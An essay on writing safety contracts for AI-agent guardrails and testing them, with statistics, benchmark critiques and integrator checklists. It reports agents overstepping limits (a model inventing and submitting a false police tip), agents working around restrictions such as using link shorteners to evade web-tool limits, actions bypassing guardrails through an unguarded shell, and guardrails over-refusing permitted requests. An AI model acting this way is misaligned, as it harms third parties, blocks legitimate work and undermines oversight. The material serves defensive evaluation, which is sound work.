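A block must also lead to a safe state. Anthropic's classifier responds by ending the task, which is sensible in a test environment. In an office, ending a task halfway might leave a customer's old bank details deleted and the new ones not yet entered. The integrator can block a typical task at each step in turn and check what state the system is left in.

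The agent's languages and tools have to be among those the supplier tested. Yang's text patterns, for example, did far worse on an unfamiliar collection of actions than on familiar ones. During a trial, the integrator can record which languages and tools the agent uses and compare them with the supplier's list.

The guardrail and the agent should not share a critical point of failure. They may share a language model, a server, a login or a source of data. If the agent can edit the guardrail's settings, one bad decision by the agent can cause harm and remove the protection against it. If both consult the same outdated customer record, both may treat an improper refund as proper. The integrator can list everything the two share, then disable or corrupt each item in a trial.

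A further assumption is that the agent does not adapt to the guardrail. A detection rate of 90% describes one attempt. If an agent rewords a blocked action and tries ten times, and each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65.

Agents do behave somewhat like this. Anthropic calls it "persistence" when Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping, and one of its examples is an agent that used link shorteners to evade the limits of its web tool. A supplier therefore shouldn't just assume that the agent gives up. The supplier can require the system to end the task after the second block, which reduces the 65% to 19%, and forbid training the agent on the guardrail's decisions. The integrator can test this by giving the agent a task it cannot complete legitimately and counting its attempts.

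Someone also has to respond to alarms, because a block may be the first sign that an agent is malfunctioning or under attack. The integrator can test this by triggering an alarm without warning the staff, preferably on a weekend, and timing the response.

Lastly, the policy has to cover the harms that matter in the particular system. The integrator can test this by listing those harms independently of the policy and then checking that a rule or safeguard covers each one. This is probably the hardest assumption to check, as an incident at Anthropic illustrates.

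### The false police tip

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the incidents into four categories, one of which is submitting sensitive forms on real websites. On 18 July 2026, during an automated test, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page, about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, had a form for sending tips to the police. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the website contained no description, and submitted the form. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police found the tip marked as spam and that nobody had forwarded it to them.

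Anthropic had prohibited the model from logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving personal data or making destructive submissions. But according to Anthropic's report, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), "the instructions did not rule out form submissions".

These instructions were given to the agent rather than enforced by a guardrail, but a guardrail that enforced them literally would have allowed the tip, because the model did not log in or create an account, left the name and contact fields empty, and did not buy or delete anything. A language-model judge might have decided that a false murder tip counts as "destructive", but a supplier could not rely on that. The guardrail would have passed tests of whether it followed its policy.

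Adding "never submit a form" to the list of forbidden actions would prevent a repetition, but the agent could still send false information by email or through a chat window. It is safer to list what the agent may do, such as reading pages and filling in forms on a test site, and to block everything else. This creates more work for the integrator and more false alarms, but if someone forgets an item, the guardrail blocks a harmless action instead of letting a harmful one through.

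Anthropic has since built tools that blocked all the cases it described, but this is weak evidence that they would block cases nobody has described yet. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, notes that Anthropic did not publish the number of incidents or the share of test runs in which they occurred, so outsiders cannot tell how often such gaps matter. Anthropic discovered the false tip only on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it.

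### A contract for the office guardrail

A supplier in a hurry might write a guarantee that is too vague, such as "If the agent is used responsibly and the guardrail is correctly installed, harmful actions are reliably blocked." An integrator cannot test whether use is responsible, and after an accident the supplier could always claim that it was not. "Harmful" covers every possible harm, and "reliably" does not specify a rate.

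In a better contract, someone could find out whether each condition is true. The version below uses invented numbers, with the same detection rates as in the earlier example of Agents A and B. The supplier guarantees those rates in any system that meets nine conditions:

1. Every tool call that changes, deletes or sends data passes through the guardrail, and the agent has no login that works by another route.
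2. With each call, the guardrail receives the user's messages, the tool's name and the complete arguments, in the format that the safety manual specifies.
3. The system holds each call until the guardrail allows it, and cancels the call after ten seconds without an answer.
4. The integrator has shown that a four-hour delay to any call does no harm and that no blocked call leaves a record half changed.
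5. The integrator has analysed what harm the agent could do, and another safeguard covers each harm that is not one of the three kinds below.
6. The agent works in English or German and uses only the 40 types of tool listed in the safety manual.
7. The agent runs on a model that the supplier has tested with this guardrail, and cannot change the guardrail's settings, software or server.
8. The system ends the task after the second block, and nobody trains the agent on the guardrail's decisions.
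9. A named person examines every block within four hours and has the authority to stop the agent.

The guarantees are as follows:

| Kind of harm | Minimum detection rate per attempt | Evidence | Further condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive file operations | 99% | 2 misses in 628 test demands | None |
| Data sent to outsiders | 90% | 38 misses in 500 | None |
| Wrong business actions | 50% | 225 misses in 500 | The guardrail also receives the current refund policy, the payment history and proof of the agent's authority |

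The nine conditions belong to strong contracts, because every customer must meet them. The third row is a weak contract, so a firm whose agent handles no refunds or other business transactions can ignore it, just as the integrator of the larger wheel loader could ignore a weak contract that didn't apply.

Each rate has 95% confidence, but the confidence that all three are correct could be as low as 85%, because each has a 5% chance of being too high. The safety manual would also have to describe the test demands in detail, because each rate depends on the mix of easy and hard cases within its kind of demand.

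The contract sets no maximum for false alarms because their number depends on the customer's harmless calls. The supplier can report the rate it measured, but the integrator has to measure its own. If the guardrail wrongly blocks 40 calls a week, the person named under condition 9 needs time to examine all of them.

Some conditions remain difficult even in this form. The analysis of harms in condition 5 could take weeks and still miss something, whereas an integrator can test the ten-second limit in an afternoon. Condition 7 excludes models the supplier has not tested, so a customer who wants a new model must wait for the supplier's results or do without the guarantee. The supplier could drop this condition to sell to more customers, but it would then have to guarantee lower rates.

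### The documentation of two guardrail models

OpenAI and IBM publish guardrail models that anyone can download. OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in two sizes in October 2025. The model reads a text and a written policy, then decides how the policy applies to the text. IBM's Granite Guardian comes with built-in criteria, and customers can add their own. Neither company presents its documentation as a safety manual, so gaps in it do not breach any standard, but an integrator would still have to fill them.

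The comparison draws on OpenAI's technical report, on OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b* and OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, and on IBM's descriptions of its model, including Ollama's *Granite Guardian 4.1*:

| Matter | OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard | IBM's Granite Guardian | What the integrator still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Text only, in OpenAI's own message format | Prompts and responses, with a criterion to apply | A way to supply the agent's actions and the relevant records |
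| Harms | Whatever the customer's policy covers | Built-in criteria, plus custom ones that the customer should test | Proof that these cover what the agent could do |
| Tool calls | No test results | A check for mistaken calls | Detection rates for harmful calls |
| Languages | Tests in 14 languages, but only as a chatbot | English only | Tests in the agent's languages |
| Speed | A warning that the model can be slow, but no maximum time | A choice between a fast yes/no answer and full reasoning | The longest delay in the real system |
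| Related models | Based on gpt-oss | Based on Granite 4.1 8B | A different model for the agent, or tests of shared failures |
| After the verdict | Developers decide what to do with it | The model returns a verdict | Blocking, a safe state and someone to handle alarms |

The row on tool calls matters most for an office agent. In the documentation of an earlier version, IBM defined this check as finding calls with errors of syntax or meaning, given the user's request and the available tools. The check could catch an agent that enters a customer's name in the amount field, but a second refund for the same purchase might contain no such error.

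The published scores do not give the missing detection rates either. OpenAI reports that the larger version got 46.3% of cases right in an internal test, but OpenAI counted a case as right only if the model applied several policies correctly at once. If there were five policies and errors were independent, for example, a model that was right 86% of the time on each policy would score about the same.

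On another test, the model had an F1 score of 82.9%. F1 combines the detection rate with precision, the share of flagged items that break the policy. The same score could result from a detection rate of 75% and a precision of 93%, or the other way round, so the detection rate can't be worked out from F1 alone. IBM's *Granite Guardian 4.1 8B* gives an F1 score of 0.79 for unfamiliar safety data, which has the same limitation.

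OpenAI states that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can still outperform the model, and that its language tests do not directly measure how well the model applies a policy. It also tested whether a user's message could trick the model into saying "access granted" against its instructions. The larger version resisted 73% of the time and the smaller one 51%. These tests used the model as a chatbot, a use OpenAI does not recommend, so they do not show how often an attacker could manipulate a guardrail, but they give an integrator good reason to test the model with tool calls that contain planted instructions.

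### Assumptions that nobody thought of

One objection is that nobody can list every assumption. The engineers at Buncefield did not know that the switch needed its padlock, and Anthropic did not foresee the police form. A long, precise contract might even make matters worse if an integrator assumes it is complete.

Engineers can reduce the problem by starting from possible harms instead of the component. For the wheel loader, Šljivo and colleagues considered two hazards, unintended movement of the arm and a hydraulic leak, in three operating situations, including driving at high speed. They asked how the controller could contribute to each hazard. For example, if the signal from the driver's lever failed to arrive, the arm might keep moving after the driver had tried to stop it, so one weak contract assumes that the signal is never missing. In the office, engineers could ask how a confidential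 file might reach an outsider even if the guardrail judges every call correctly. They would probably identify shared folders, forwarding rules and other programs with access to the same files. But a hazard analysis cannot find the causes of a harm that nobody has considered.

The component can also refuse to act outside its stated range. The office guardrail can block any call with missing arguments or an unlisted tool, even if nobody anticipated why such a call would arise. The supplier has to word this guarantee so that it doesn't assume the input is valid. One of the wheel loader's strong contracts assumes that the ground speed is between 0 and 200 km/h, and guarantees that the controller switches off if the speed is outside that range. Read literally, the contract guarantees nothing about a speed outside the range, because such a speed violates its assumption.

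Refusal works only for conditions the component can observe. A guardrail can count the characters in a command, but it cannot detect an action that bypasses it. It needs a separate classifier to recognise an unsupported language, and that classifier also makes errors. Refusing is also unsafe in some systems, such as a car whose driver has just told it to stop.

Operating limits help even when nobody can identify the missing assumption. The wheel loader's controller switches off above its speed limit, whatever might have gone wrong at higher speeds. If the payment system allows the office agent at most 20 refunds a day of up to €200 each, the agent cannot pay out more than €4,000 in a day, even if the guardrail fails completely. The integrator still has to trust the payment system, but a simple limit there is much easier to verify than whether a judge assesses refunds correctly. However, the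 firm must handle larger refunds some other way, and no such limit can undo the leak of a single very sensitive file.

Engineers will still discover new assumptions after the supplier issues the contract. Šljivo and colleagues describe a component whose guaranteed timing depends on the settings of the compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions. If a related component's timing contract does not mention those settings, the engineers must add the assumption or write a new contract. They must then reassess the component's other timing contracts, but not those about unrelated behaviour. The supplier of a guardrail sold to many firms must also tell every existing customer about the new assumption, because any of them may already be violating it.

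## Testing a guardrail before the agent is known

A supplier that promises detection rates in a safety contract needs test results to support them before it has seen the customer's agent. Fixed rules and language-model judges need different tests, because an engineer can check a rule for every input but can only sample a judge's decisions.

### Checking the fixed rules

Suppose a rule blocks a refund unless the order exists, the agent's authority is active, nobody has refunded the order before and the amount is within a limit. These four conditions have 16 combinations, so an engineer can test them all, along with amounts just below, at and just above the limit.

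Rules about files are harder to test, because a computer accepts endless ways of writing the same location. In "reports/../accounts/ledger", the two dots mean "go back up one folder", so a call to delete that file removes it from the accounts folder even though the name starts with "reports". Nobody can test every such name, so the supplier needs a proof, like the one in *LEANGUARD*, or an extra step that converts every name to a standard form before checking it against the rule.

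Both proof and exhaustive testing compare the rule with a precise statement of the policy, and writing one can expose gaps. Jing and colleagues translated the policies behind their 200 authorization cases into 50 formal expressions and evaluated them with two separately written programs. Both programs matched the experts' labels in 198 cases. The other two remained undecided because the formal version was stricter about who had to issue an approval. A supplier should want to find this kind of disagreement during testing, since a rule can enforce only one of the two readings.

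A formal policy can also supply the correct answers for testing a judge. Jing and colleagues collected 1,594 access requests from public examples for OpenFGA and Cedar, two programs that use written rules to determine whether a request is permitted. Although OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard had judged all 160 of the natural-language test cases correctly, it got only 84.2% of the 1,215 access requests set aside for testing right, mainly because it refused 174 of the 767 requests that the rules permitted.

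### How many demands a test needs

If a guardrail misses a share p of demands, the chance that it catches n independent demands in a row is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

A guardrail that misses 1% of demands has a 0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049 probability of handling 300 demands without a miss, and a guardrail with a higher miss rate has a lower probability. About 300 demands without a miss therefore support a miss rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. When there are no misses, dividing three by the number of demands gives roughly the same limit.

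A test that allows more misses needs more demands. To support a miss rate below 1% with 95% confidence, the supplier needs 299 demands with no misses, 473 with one, or 628 with two. The last of these is the result in the office guardrail's contract. The supplier has to choose the number of demands in advance, because the 95% confidence no longer holds if it keeps adding demands until the result looks good enough.

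Many papers report a two-sided interval, which is a little wider because it leaves 2.5% at each end. *CertClaim* (2026), a study of how to verify which model a coding service uses, reports such intervals for false-alarm rates. One method raised no false alarms in 42 tests of honest services, but its upper limit was 8.4%, so a published rate of "0%" can be compatible with a true rate of about one in twelve. Another raised none in 84 tests, and its upper limit was 4.3%.

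The demands must also be independent. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to attack agents running in auto mode, Claude Code's guardrail. None of 720 attacks succeeded against any of three Claude models. But these were 72 scenarios, each run ten times. If repeated runs of a scenario nearly always end the same way, the test contains little more than 72 independent cases, and the upper limit on the attack success rate is about 4% instead of 0.4%.

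This test shows even less about the guardrail itself. Without auto mode, only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, which is consistent with two successes in 2,160 attempts. The guardrail therefore had almost no otherwise successful attacks to block.

Real demands are hard to collect in such numbers. Agent B in the earlier example attempts ten destructive file operations in 100,000 actions, so the supplier would have to watch three million actions to see 300 of them. Suppliers therefore stage most demands. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding work, so the staged demands at least had realistic surroundings. The statistical limit still applies only to demands like those in the sample, however many the supplier stages.

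### What to vary and what to hold back

Each kind of harm needs its own demands, because detection rates can differ widely between kinds. Within each kind, the supplier should vary the model that runs the agent, its tools, the format and length of the record the guardrail reads, and the language. Six models, four formats, three lengths and two languages make 144 combinations before the tools vary. With 300 demands per combination for each of three kinds of harm, the test would need about 130,000 demands.

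The supplier could instead spread a smaller number of demands across the combinations. If it divides 600 demands of one kind evenly among six models, each model contributes 100. If the guardrail misses none of a model's 100 demands, that supports a miss rate below about 3% for that model. The supplier could discover that the guardrail does badly with one of the models, but it could not promise a 99% catch rate for each of them.

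Every harmful test case should have a harmless counterpart. *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes software that generates both. It writes a record in which an agent does something harmful, then rewrites the record from the dangerous step onwards, once so that the agent refuses and once so that it finds a safe alternative. It also writes a harmless task that uses the same tools. Zheng and colleagues use these records to train a guardrail, but the records would also suit testing, because a guardrail that blocks every use of a risky tool would fail the harmless cases.

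The supplier should also keep some agents, tools and formats away from the people who develop the guardrail. For the office guardrail, the division might look like this:

| Feature | Used in development | Kept for the final test |
|---|---|---|
| Agent model | Five models from three companies | Two models from other companies |
| Tools | 30 of the 40 types in the contract | The other ten |
| Record format | Chat transcript and one structured log | A different structured log |
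| Length | Up to 20 steps | 50 to 100 steps |
| Language | English and German | None, as the contract covers only these two |

Apollo gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks, and Anthropic strengthened the guardrail against them. Apollo then tested the new version on held-out attacks, which Anthropic had never seen. It caught about half of the held-out attacks that the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the old version had caught. The improvement therefore extended beyond the attacks that Anthropic had studied. Once a supplier changes its guardrail in response to a held-out case, that case has become part of development, and the next test needs new cases.

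### Chat guardrails on agent records

Many guardrail models learned from chat, where the danger is in what somebody writes. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory tested several of them on agents for *AgentDoG* (2026), which also introduces the laboratory's own guardrail of that name. The test collection, ATBench, had 500 records of agents using tools, with about nine turns each. Half were harmful. The false alarm rates below follow from the published detection rates and precision:

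| Model | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 6.8% | 0% |
| Qwen3Guard | 10.8% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 16.4% | 0% |
| PolyGuard | 87.6% | 40% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B), a general model | 99.2% | 100% |
| AgentDoG (4B) | 95.6% | 10% |

The first three models missed most of the harmful records. *AgentDoG* attributes this to their training on short conversations, which leads them to overlook a dangerous step in the middle of a long record. They may still filter chats well, but a supplier could not assume their chat results would hold for an office agent. Llama 3.1 has the highest detection rate in the table because it flagged almost everything, including all 250 harmless records.

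AgentDoG did much better, and on tools that were not in its training data. But the 10% false alarm rate would be a problem in an office where, say, only one record in 100 is harmful, because the guardrail would raise about ten false alarms for each harmful record it caught.

### From whole records to single actions

A guardrail that works before an action runs has to judge one proposed call with only the earlier steps as context. Zheng and colleagues tested whether AgentDoG's training helped with this task by comparing it with Qwen3-4B, the general model it was built from. AgentDoG was more accurate on three collections of whole records, averaging 74.1% against Qwen3-4B's 70.5%, but far less accurate on two collections of single actions, with 52.5% against 79.3%.

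AgentDoG recognised 98.8% of the unsafe cases but only 26.5% of the safe ones, so it would have wrongly blocked almost three-quarters of them. Qwen3-4B had the opposite fault, recognising 98.9% of the safe cases but only 22.2% of the unsafe ones.

The likely reason is that AgentDoG learned to decide whether anything in a record was unsafe. Suppose a web page tells the agent to send out a customer list, but the agent's next call only saves a draft. The record contains something suspicious, but the call is harmless. A supplier therefore has to test its guardrail on the same kind of input the guardrail will receive in use. For the office guardrail, that is the user's request and one proposed call.

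Zheng and colleagues trained their own guardrail, StepGuard, on both tasks. It reached 84.8% accuracy on single actions and 83.0% on whole records. When they attached it to a working agent and tested it on AgentHarm, a set of tasks that includes harmful requests, the score for malicious actions fell from 22.8 to 3.4, but the share of harmless tasks that the agent completed also fell, from 70.9% to 52.8%. Accuracy on stored records did not measure how much ordinary work the guardrail would stop.

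### Unfamiliar formats and thresholds

The same harmful act can reach a guardrail as a chat message, a tool call or a line in a log of several agents working together. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *UNIGUARD*, compared guardrails on three collections that differed in format or in the policy to apply. These are some of the F1 scores, which combine detection rate and precision:

| Guardrail | ATBench: agent records | PolicyGuardBench: compliance with stated policies | DynaBench: user-defined policies |
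|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard (0.6B) | 9.8 | 4.3 | 56.7 |
| AgentDoG (4B) | 71.1 | 60.6 | 65.9 |
| PolicyGuard (4B) | 7.1 | 87.6 | 72.0 |
| UniGuard (0.6B) | 66.4 | 64.8 | 74.9 |

PolicyGuard was the best of these on the collection that matched its training and the worst on agent records. A supplier that had tested it only on the matching collection would have missed its weakness on agent records.

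UniGuard is Qwen3Guard after further training. Pham and colleagues rewrote 1,000 safety cases as conversations, agent records and records of several agents, to teach the model to give the same verdict whatever the format. Its scores rose sharply, but its F1 of 66.4 is hard to interpret. If half the records in a collection are harmful, a guardrail that flags every record scores 66.7. Llama 3.1 scored 66.3 on ATBench in this way. A buyer would need UniGuard's false alarm rate to know how well it distinguishes harmful records from harmless ones.

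Pham and colleagues found evidence that training on several formats helps with some other formats. They do not claim that UniGuard can handle entirely new domains, tools or policies, and they warn that their synthetic records may be simpler than those of real agents.

They also measured how well each guardrail's confidence matched its accuracy. For every public guardrail they tested, the two differed by more than 30 percentage points on average in at least one unfamiliar collection. This is a serious problem for a guardrail that refers doubtful calls to a person, because it may be confident about the calls it gets wrong. UniGuard's error was between 6 and 10 points.

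The threshold at which a guardrail intervenes may not transfer either. In *DreamGuard*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a guardrail that gives each step a risk score. They set its thresholds so that only a small share of harmless records from one collection would trigger an alarm, then used the same thresholds on three other collections. The false alarm rate was 3.7% on new records from the original collection, but 9.8%, 13.6% and 29.4% on the others. The 3.7% figure is uncertain because the published percentages fit a test with only 27 harmless records, one of which set off an alarm.

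Lin and colleagues suggest adjusting the thresholds with data from the guardrail's deployment environment. A supplier working out of context has no such data. It can publish the range of false alarm rates it found and let the integrator adjust a setting. Changing that setting also changes the detection rate, so the contract needs a guaranteed rate for each permitted setting.

### Harmless text that changes the verdict

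A guardrail may also change its verdict because of material unrelated to the danger. In *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, She, Peterson and colleagues (2025) gave five guardrail models 6,795 harmful requests, first alone and then with five passages from Wikipedia. Chatbots often receive documents this way, a practice called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The passages were harmless, so the correct verdict stayed the same.

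On average, the models changed their verdict on 10.9% of requests, and 72% of the changes were from right to wrong. Llama Guard 4 was the least stable, changing its verdict on 24% of requests. Nearly all of its changes were for the worse, so the passages made it miss roughly a fifth of all requests. When the models judged chatbots' answers instead of users' requests, they changed 8.4% of their verdicts. She et al. labelled 150 of those changes by hand and found that 64% were for the worse.

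A single passage was enough to cause most of the changes, and adding more made little difference. Random passages also changed verdicts, but for most models they did so less often than relevant passages. More reasoning and a prompt that mentioned the extra context helped only slightly.

These tests used chat requests, so the percentages do not apply directly to tool calls. But Anthropic found a similar effect while designing auto mode. The judge did worse on cases of overstepping when it also received the agent's messages and the tools' results, which is one reason Anthropic removes them. The office guardrail can't avoid extra material so easily, because it needs the refund policy and the payment history to recognise an improper refund. Its supplier should run each demand with minimal context, with a realistic amount, and with a long, irrelevant customer file, then count how often the verdict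 changes.

### The same check on four agents

Few tests keep the guardrail fixed and change the agent. Verma, Prasun and Kumar (2026), in *RAIL Guard*, did so with 400 staged scenarios involving payments, health records, email, files and system administration. They ran each scenario on four agent models, without a guardrail and with different kinds of check. One check read only the agent's text, and another examined the proposed tool call. The table gives the rate of unsafe tool calls that went ahead:

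| Agent model | No guardrail | Check on the text | Check on the tool call |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 8.0% | 7.2% | 5.2% |
| GPT-5.3 | 16.8% | 14.0% | 13.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.0% | 2.4% | 6.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.6% | 8.8% | 5.6% |

The check on the text reduced Claude's unsafe calls by 70%, but the other models' by only 8% to 17%. Verma and colleagues explain that when Claude refuses in words, it usually doesn't make the call either, so its text is a good guide to its actions. A supplier that had tested this check only with Claude would have greatly overestimated how well it works with the other models.

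The check on the tool call reduced unsafe calls by between 15% (Claude) and 42% (Gemini). The percentages are consistent with 250 harmful scenarios per model, which would mean Claude's unsafe calls fell from 20 to 17 and Gemini's from 24 to 14. With counts this small, the difference between the two models could be due to chance.

GPT-5.3 made twice as many unsafe calls as GPT-5.2, even though its written answers had failed a separate evaluation less often (9.4% against 17.0%). The supplier therefore can't choose a representative set of test agents by how safe their written answers look.

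Verma and colleagues, who work for the company that makes RAIL Guard, report that the checks did not reduce the number of tasks completed. But they give the completion rate as about 71% in one place and between 34% and 38% in another, so this finding needs confirmation.

### Two miss rates for auto mode

Anthropic's 17% miss rate for overstepping comes from 52 real cases in which employees refused the action at the time or somebody flagged it later. The sample therefore leaves out overstepping that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a guardrail to detect.

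The 17% miss rate also reflects a choice to accept more misses in exchange for fewer false alarms. Auto mode first makes a quick decision about each call, then reasons more carefully about any call it would block. The quick stage alone missed only 6.6% of the real cases but blocked 8.5% of harmless calls. Adding the second stage cut false alarms to 0.4% and raised the miss rate to 17%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change may not be agreeing to let it overwrite the shared history.

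In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Code's auto mode on 128 scenarios built from four routine jobs, such as deleting old branches of code and restarting a service. The scenarios varied in how specific the request was, how far the damage could spread and how risky the action was. According to besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, 115 of the 142 actions that the guardrail should have stopped went ahead, a miss rate of 81%. The guardrail also blocked 22 of 111 acceptable actions.

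The counts imply that 51 of the 115 missed harmful actions never reached the judge. Auto mode's fixed rules let some actions through without review, including changes to files inside the project folder, because users can inspect and undo those changes. The judge reviewed the other 91 harmful actions and missed 70% of them. If Ji and colleagues had tested only the judge, they would have overlooked nearly half of the misses.

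The two figures could both be correct, because the 17% covers overstepping that Anthropic's employees noticed, while the 81% covers scenarios that test the limits of the user's permission. A firm whose staff give vague instructions might come closer to 81%. Ji and colleagues published their results in April 2026, and Anthropic has since given the judge more information about the code it protects, so the current rate may be lower. Another Claude model did the labelling, with some human checks.

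### Weaknesses of the tests themselves

A guardrail's test results are only as reliable as the test's labels, and labellers disagree. Four language models judged whether each of ATBench's 500 records was safe, and they disagreed on 227. Experts reviewed all of those, but people checked only a fifth of the 273 records on which the models agreed. Three of the labelling models, QwQ, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, also appear in the results, and their scores may be higher because they helped set the labels.

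Human experts agree more often. In Jing and colleagues' study, three people with security experience gave the same label in 186 of 200 cases. Discussing the other 14 overturned the majority's first label in three. A test with 2% of its labels wrong cannot show that a guardrail misses fewer than 1% of demands unless someone re-examines every apparent miss and a good sample of the apparent catches.

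Staged demands differ from real ones in ways that are hard to measure. In ATBench, software chose a type of risk and planned a task around it, and language models then wrote the user's request, the tools' results and the agent's actions, so no working agent made the mistakes. The laboratory's filters for such records keep an unsafe record only if its harm is observable, which makes labelling easier but may remove subtle mistakes, such as a refund that is improper only because of an earlier one.

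Researchers also tend to test their own products. The main published results for AgentDoG, StepGuard, UniGuard, DreamGuard, RAIL Guard and auto mode all come from their makers or from testers the makers hired. The laboratory behind AgentDoG also used the same procedure to generate the training data and the test. The laboratory reported an F1 of 93.0 on ATBench, whereas Zheng and colleagues reported 68.8 and Pham and colleagues 71.1.

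The later papers probably used a newer and harder version of ATBench, so the gap may not reflect bias. GPT-5.2's score fell by a similar amount, from 90.7 in *AgentDoG* to 66.5 in *UNIGUARD*. A certificate that cites a benchmark should therefore give its exact version, and preferably a simple comparison model's results on the same cases.

Some conditions are missing from most of these tests. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that theirs did not cover open-ended collections of tools, longer tasks, several agents working together or attackers who adapt to the guardrail. A supplier that wants to sell to customers who face these conditions has to build the tests itself.

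### Whether a panel of agents can represent an unknown one

A supplier might assemble a varied panel of test agents and hope that a new customer's agent will resemble them. A reasonable argument for this is that the office guardrail receives only the user's request, the proposed call and any records the integrator supplies, so it makes no difference which agent produced a given input. The panel therefore doesn't have to include every agent, as long as its members together produce the kinds of calls that customers' agents will make.

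Zheng and colleagues found some support for this kind of generalisation. They trained one version of their guardrail on two sources of risk, malicious users and instructions planted in outside material, and tested it on six others, such as faulty tool descriptions. It was 74.9% accurate, close to the 76.8% of a version trained on all eight sources. The model they started from was 49.6% accurate. But every case came from the same benchmark, so the style of the records stayed the same even when the source of risk changed.

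When a supplier makes a claim about new agents, the sample size is the number of agents tested, so running more demands on the same few does not increase it. Suppose the guardrail reaches its promised rate with all ten agents on a panel. By the same formula as before, it could still fall short with up to 26% of agents, at 95% confidence. To bring that down to 10%, the guardrail would need to reach its promised rate with all 29 agents on a larger panel. Both figures assume that the panel is a random sample of customers' agents, but a supplier usually picks models that are popular or easy to obtain. Several may also come from the same company and make similar mistakes.

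A panel is more useful for finding weaknesses. The supplier can choose agents that differ as much as possible, then add some that are likely to be hard for the guardrail to handle. One might keep rewording blocked calls, another might receive very vague requests, and a third might run on the same model as the judge. If the detection rate varies little across the panel, the supplier has some reason to expect a similar rate with other agents. If it varies a lot, the supplier should find out which feature of the agents causes the variation and write it into the contract as an assumption.

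The supplier should base the guarantee on the agent with which the guardrail has the lowest detection rate, but the lowest measured rate may be low partly by chance. If the true detection rate were 90% with every agent, and the supplier tested the guardrail on 100 demands with each of ten agents, chance alone would typically make the lowest result about 85%. Running several hundred new demands with that agent would show whether the guardrail really does worse with it.

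The office contract avoids part of the problem by covering only models that the supplier has tested, so the panel doesn't have to represent untested ones. The customer's instructions, tools and records will still differ from the supplier's, and these differences can change the demands on the guardrail even when the model is the same.

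## Checking the guardrail in the system it will protect

Suppose a furniture wholesaler buys the office guardrail for its agent, which handles about 200 tasks a week with about 50 actions each. The supplier guarantees the minimum detection rates given earlier (99% for destructive file operations, 90% for data leaks and 50% for wrong business actions) if the contract's nine conditions hold. The wholesaler has to check whether they hold, and then whether the guarded agent is safe enough to use.

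An integrator can do this in seven steps. The cheapest come first, because any of them may end the project:

1. Match each condition to evidence from this system.
2. Trace every path by which the agent can act, and confirm that the guardrail covers it.
3. Stage harmful actions and check that the guardrail stops them.
4. Test delays, crashes and missing context.
5. Estimate how many demands of each kind this agent produces.
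6. Measure the agent and the guardrail together.
7. Accept the guardrail, accept it with restrictions, or reject it.

The wholesaler should work on copies of its records and mailboxes until the last step, since the tests may show that the guardrail doesn't work. It should also write down before the tests how much harm it can tolerate, or it may be tempted to fit the limit to the result.

### Evidence for each condition

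For each condition, somebody writes down what evidence would show that it holds, who will collect that evidence and what result would count as failure. The evidence has to come from the wholesaler's own system, because a diagram in which every tool call passes through the guardrail shows only what the designers intended.

According to OpenAI's documentation for its agent toolkit, developers can attach guardrails to the tools they define themselves, but these guardrails do not run on tools that OpenAI hosts, or on the built-in tools for running shell commands, operating a computer and editing files. An integrator who tested a guardrail on one self-defined tool might wrongly conclude that it covers every tool the agent uses.

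### Tracing the agent's paths

Even specialists can miscount the paths. *Governed MCP* (2026) describes an operating system that checks agents' tool calls, and the paper's first version claimed that the system checked all 123 paths. The author withdrew that claim after a recount found 59 paths, of which the system checked 43. *Metis* (2026) notes that gaps can arise because an agent can often produce the same effect through several tools, which may pass through different checks. The wholesaler should therefore start from effects, such as a file leaving the company, and list every tool that could cause each one.

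It then has to try the paths. The software that Toyoda and colleagues built for this first tries an action that the guardrail must refuse, and continues only if the guardrail refuses it and logs the refusal. Without this check, a guardrail still starting up would look like one with gaps. The software then performs a fixed set of actions and compares the guardrail's log with an independent record from the operating system's kernel. Even when the log contains a refusal, the software checks the kernel's record to confirm that the action did not happen.

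Toyoda and colleagues tested controls on 15 actions, of which seven were tool calls. The other eight included writing files, starting programs and opening network connections. An agent's own permission checks combined with a gateway covered all seven tool calls but none of the other actions. A control in the kernel covered no tool calls and seven of the other eight actions, missing one network transmission because of a documented gap. All three controls together would have covered 14 of the 15 actions, but the researchers did not test that combination.

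### A second route past the guardrail

Suppose the wholesaler makes this comparison and finds file deletions and an upload in the kernel's record that are missing from the guardrail's log. The first condition has failed, because the agent converts documents with a built-in shell whose commands never reach the guardrail.

If a share b of demands bypasses a guardrail that catches a share c of the rest, the detection rate is (1 − b)c. Suppose 60% of this agent's destructive file operations and a third of its data leaks go through the shell. The guardrail then catches only 40% of the former instead of 99%, and 60% of the latter instead of 90%. The wholesaler has several possible repairs:

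| Repair | Advantage | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the shell with a tool that only converts documents | Closes the route | The agent loses every other use of the shell |
| Send shell commands through the guardrail | The agent keeps the shell | The guardrail may not see what a command will do |
| Confine the shell to one folder without network access | Prevents both harms without judging any command | Someone must maintain the confinement and test it for gaps |
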